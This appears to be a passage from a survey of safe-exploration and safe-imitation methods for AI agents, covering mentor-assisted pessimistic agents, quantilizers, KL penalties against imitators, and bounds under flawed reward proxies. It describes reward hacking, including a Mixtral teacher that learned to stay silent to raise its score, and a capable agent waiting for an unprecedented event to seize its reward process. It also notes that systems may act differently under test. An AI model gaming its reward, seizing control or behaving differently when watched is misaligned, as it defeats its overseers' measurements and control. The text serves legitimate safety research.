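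*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner needs some outside help when mistakes are permanent. In its example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. Some approaches assume that every mistake is reversible or that the agent already knows what is dangerous, but Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor more realistic for high-stakes uses. For instance, a human doctor might supervise AI surgeons and take over in difficult cases.

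### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that learns while it acts and can ask a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action. The agent starts with a set of world models, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. The set can include every environment that a computer can simulate, so the environment need not be a Markov decision process. The agent assigns each model a probability, which it updates with Bayes' rule.

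1. Take the most probable world models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models, and call that return Y.
3. Draw one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor's policy at random, according to their current probabilities. Let X be the return that this mentor would earn in this world.
4. Draw a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

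Suppose the agent has four world models and two possible plans, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World model | Probability | Return of familiar plan | Return of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three models. The worst-case return is 0.5 for the familiar plan and 0.1 for the new one, so the agent chooses the familiar plan, although the new plan has the higher average return (0.75 versus 0.59). With β = 0.8, it would consider only the first two models and choose the new plan.

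The agent may still ask the mentor. Suppose β is 0.95 and step 3 yields model 1 and a mentor who would choose the new plan. Then X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks the mentor 20% of the time. The agent therefore leaves exploration to the mentor, and asks more often when the mentor might earn much more.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same situation, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the agent's world models include the true environment, that its hypotheses include the mentor's policy, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

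This result is weaker than a certificate of safe policy improvement in two ways. It holds only in the limit, so it does not bound how long the agent will take to reach the mentor's level. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current state, and Plaut and colleagues object that such comparisons ignore earlier errors. For example, an agent that has wrecked a car would pass, because the mentor could do no better with the wrecked car.

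Another theorem by Cohen and Hutter partly answers this objection. Let E be an event that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the initial probability of a particular world model. This model matches the real environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Experience cannot rule it out while E has never happened. As long as the agent takes this model into account, causing E has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

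The designers do not have to describe E, but they need extreme pessimism if w_E is small. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the probability of causing E below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new disaster of some kind would probably not be the first to cure a disease, unless the mentor took the decisive step.

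The agent can still exceed its mentor at familiar tasks. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would use any pattern that is 99% likely to be real, and that people often miss such patterns. This suggests the agent would be better than people at drawing conclusions from evidence but reluctant to do anything unprecedented.

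Nobody can run this agent in a realistic environment, because Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm evaluates every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a model for practical approximations.

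Plaut and colleagues avoid the search over world models by assuming that what an agent learns in one situation also applies to similar ones. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. They prove that both its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help tend to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The comparison starts the agent and the mentor in the same state, so the agent's earlier errors count.

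The guarantee still requires a lot of experience. Over T steps, the bound on the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than the mentor.

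### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler compromise between imitation and optimisation called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how often people take each action in a given situation. It ranks the actions by estimated value and chooses at random from the top fraction q of D. With this D, it imitates people when q = 1, and as q approaches zero it chooses the action with the highest estimated value among those people take.

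Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a, and c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected cost therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. This bound holds even for costs nobody has thought to measure, which is the method's main attraction.

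The table shows how much this protection reduces performance. The figures assume that the estimated values of people's actions follow a normal distribution and that the expected cost of human behaviour is one in a million.

| q | Average estimated value, in standard deviations above the human average | Upper bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.0001 |
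| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | 1 |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer samples from the 1% of human choices with the highest estimated value, and its expected cost is at most one in ten thousand. As q shrinks further, the gains in estimated value get smaller, but the bound on expected cost grows in proportion to 1/q.

If people take an action once in 10¹² cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with probability at most one in 10¹⁰. To choose it reliably, the quantilizer would need q of about 10⁻¹², and the bound on the expected cost would be a million, which rules out nothing if the largest possible cost is 1. A quantilizer can therefore be very good by human standards, but the guarantee does not extend to strategies that people would almost never choose.

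Best-of-N sampling gives the same kind of bound. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the N samples, so each answer becomes at most N times as likely as it was under the baseline policy.

The bound weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. If it quantilizes ten successive decisions with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of choices can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

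Carey also finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the stated reward can only overestimate true performance, or can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the error can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee, since people's average behaviour may be acceptable only because of some actions with large hidden benefits, which a quantilizer might drop.

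Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In a jumping task, for example, the stated reward measured how far the robot leaned forward, although the aim was to stay upright and move forward. Quantilizers achieved higher true performance than ordinary optimisation in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the jumping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. Carey only approximated true quantilizers, by training neural networks on the best human runs, and this may explain part of the difference.

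*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further objections. First, lowering q seems to improve performance but increase the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails, and designers have no clear way to choose a safe value. Second, a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds another system.

MIRI's summary suggests an answer to the second objection. If people would very rarely hand a decision to an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This answer is weaker for a system that does AI research, because building optimisers is a normal part of that work.

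### When closeness to an imitator fails

Nobody knows exactly how likely people are to take each action, so developers use a model trained to predict what people will do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people the model imitates.

For example, suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but an imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, since the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

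Cohen and colleagues argue mainly about agents for which a nearly maximal reward is itself a sign of danger, because a sufficiently capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy should at least prevent that.

An ideal imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person it imitates behaves, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event E happens, and afterwards predicts whatever earns nearly maximal reward. If the second hypothesis takes m more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻ᵐ times the weight of the first. Until E happens, both make the same predictions, so data cannot change this ratio.

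Once E happens, the agent can use this remaining weight to switch to the reward-seeking policy. The switch adds at most about 0.69m to the KL divergence over the agent's whole life. With m = 100, that is at most about 69, or 0.00007 per action over a million actions. A per-action limit that looks strict would therefore not prevent the switch.

More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

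They tested part of the argument by training a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher talking to a student. Another copy of Mixtral played the student, and the teacher earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. A copy without this training served as the imitator. They allowed a total KL divergence of either 10 or 20 over each 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to say almost nothing, and the student then often gave empty replies too. Each of the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20, the teacher also removed blank lines so that more replies would fit into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few responses, because the imitator was likely to continue the silence once it had begun. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty responses were at least as frequent.

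A KL budget of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000 under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that the teacher keeps saying nothing to the student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. This suggests that the trained model was further from human behaviour than from the imitator.

The experiment supports the claim that a learner can move an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty. It does not test the most worrying part of the theory, in which a capable agent waits for a new event and then pursues maximal reward. The harm was also minor. Cohen and colleagues had to discard one of seven trained models because it had not learned to earn much reward.

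These models would probably have failed a held-out test with a better judge. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the original model to the one with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases, and to the one with a budget of 10 in 85%. But they would have passed a test that used the original reward. Testing protects against this failure only if the judge can recognise bad behaviour, which is harder when the behaviour is more sophisticated than staying silent.

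### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
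|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | 0.1 |

If the true model of the person is among those considered, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. An agent under such a limit cannot take action C if model 1 is correct.

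The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Cohen and colleagues cite its proof that the cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, so the agent asks less and less often.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so there is no experimental evidence for the remedy. Several neural networks together might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might fail to account for the same possibility. They also accept that the method limits what a superhuman system could achieve. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and offer no route to the best possible performance.

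### When the score does not track what matters

Staying close to a trusted policy can fail as a safeguard, even with a perfect copy of that policy, because of errors in the score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the size of these errors affects training with a KL penalty. If extremely large errors are sufficiently rare, a weaker penalty leads to better results. If they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies reach arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty, yet are no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to be the safer kind, but they warn that future rewards may not be, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in many real-world applications.

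A stricter form of closeness can give a guarantee about the unknown true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the score and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that occur under the baseline. It then limits the chi-square divergence χ² between how often the two policies use each situation and action. The true reward is certain to improve if the average score rises, in standard deviations, by more than

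√( (1 − r²) χ² ).

With r = 0.9, the score has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations when χ² = 1, and by more than 4.4 when χ² = 100. In the paper's experiments, this kind of penalty improved true performance in every environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the result and adopts the earlier paper's definition of reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level, which is the failure that a certificate of safe policy improvement should exclude.

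The guarantee needs a value for the correlation r, so someone must be able to judge the true reward of at least a sample of the baseline's behaviour. The guarantee also excludes any policy that takes actions the baseline never takes, because its χ² divergence from the baseline is infinite. Using the previous model as the baseline at each step relaxes this limit, but someone must then check the correlation again on behaviour that people may find harder to judge.

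*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model is meant not to overestimate unfamiliar answers, and training with it worked without a KL penalty. The penalty excluded some good policies far from the reference model. Dropping it leaves more room for improvement, but the protection then depends entirely on the reward model being pessimistic enough.

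### Rare disasters

Most certificates compare average scores, and averages hardly reflect rare disasters. If scores run from 0 to 1, a disaster counts no more than an ordinary wrong answer. One disaster in a million tasks changes the average by at most 0.000001, far less than the margin of 0.024 in the earlier comparison on 10,000 prompts. Scoring a disaster as −1,000 would give it more weight but would also widen the margin to more than 24.

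A developer can test for disasters separately, but this takes many runs. If a disaster has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n runs without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that a system causes fewer than one disaster in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million test tasks without a disaster. The test tasks must also resemble real use, and the system must not behave differently when it recognises a test.

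A comparison with people can help because people have a much longer record than any new system. Suppose people have made three billion decisions of some kind without a particular disaster. The disaster's rate is then below about one in a billion, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep it below about one in ten million. Showing this by testing the quantilizer directly would take about 30 million runs. But this bound holds only if the quantilizer draws on people's actual behaviour. A learned imitator may give the disastrous action a higher probability than people do, so it would need its own long record.

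In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes estimating an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm and using that bound as a guardrail. This would address rare disasters directly instead of through an average. Bengio lists errors in the learned predictor as an open problem, since the system would need to correct for them conservatively.

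A system can also go beyond a trusted policy while keeping that policy as a fallback. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent at each step adds the cost so far to a worst-case estimate of the cost of handing over control. If the total would reach a limit, the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the run. With probability 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit, although this too is a limit on an average. The method allows actions that the trusted policy would never take, so it is less restrictive than a quantilizer. However, the trusted policy must be able to recover from whatever situation the agent has created. A human driver can take over from an AI driver at normal speeds, but not during a manoeuvre that requires superhuman reactions.
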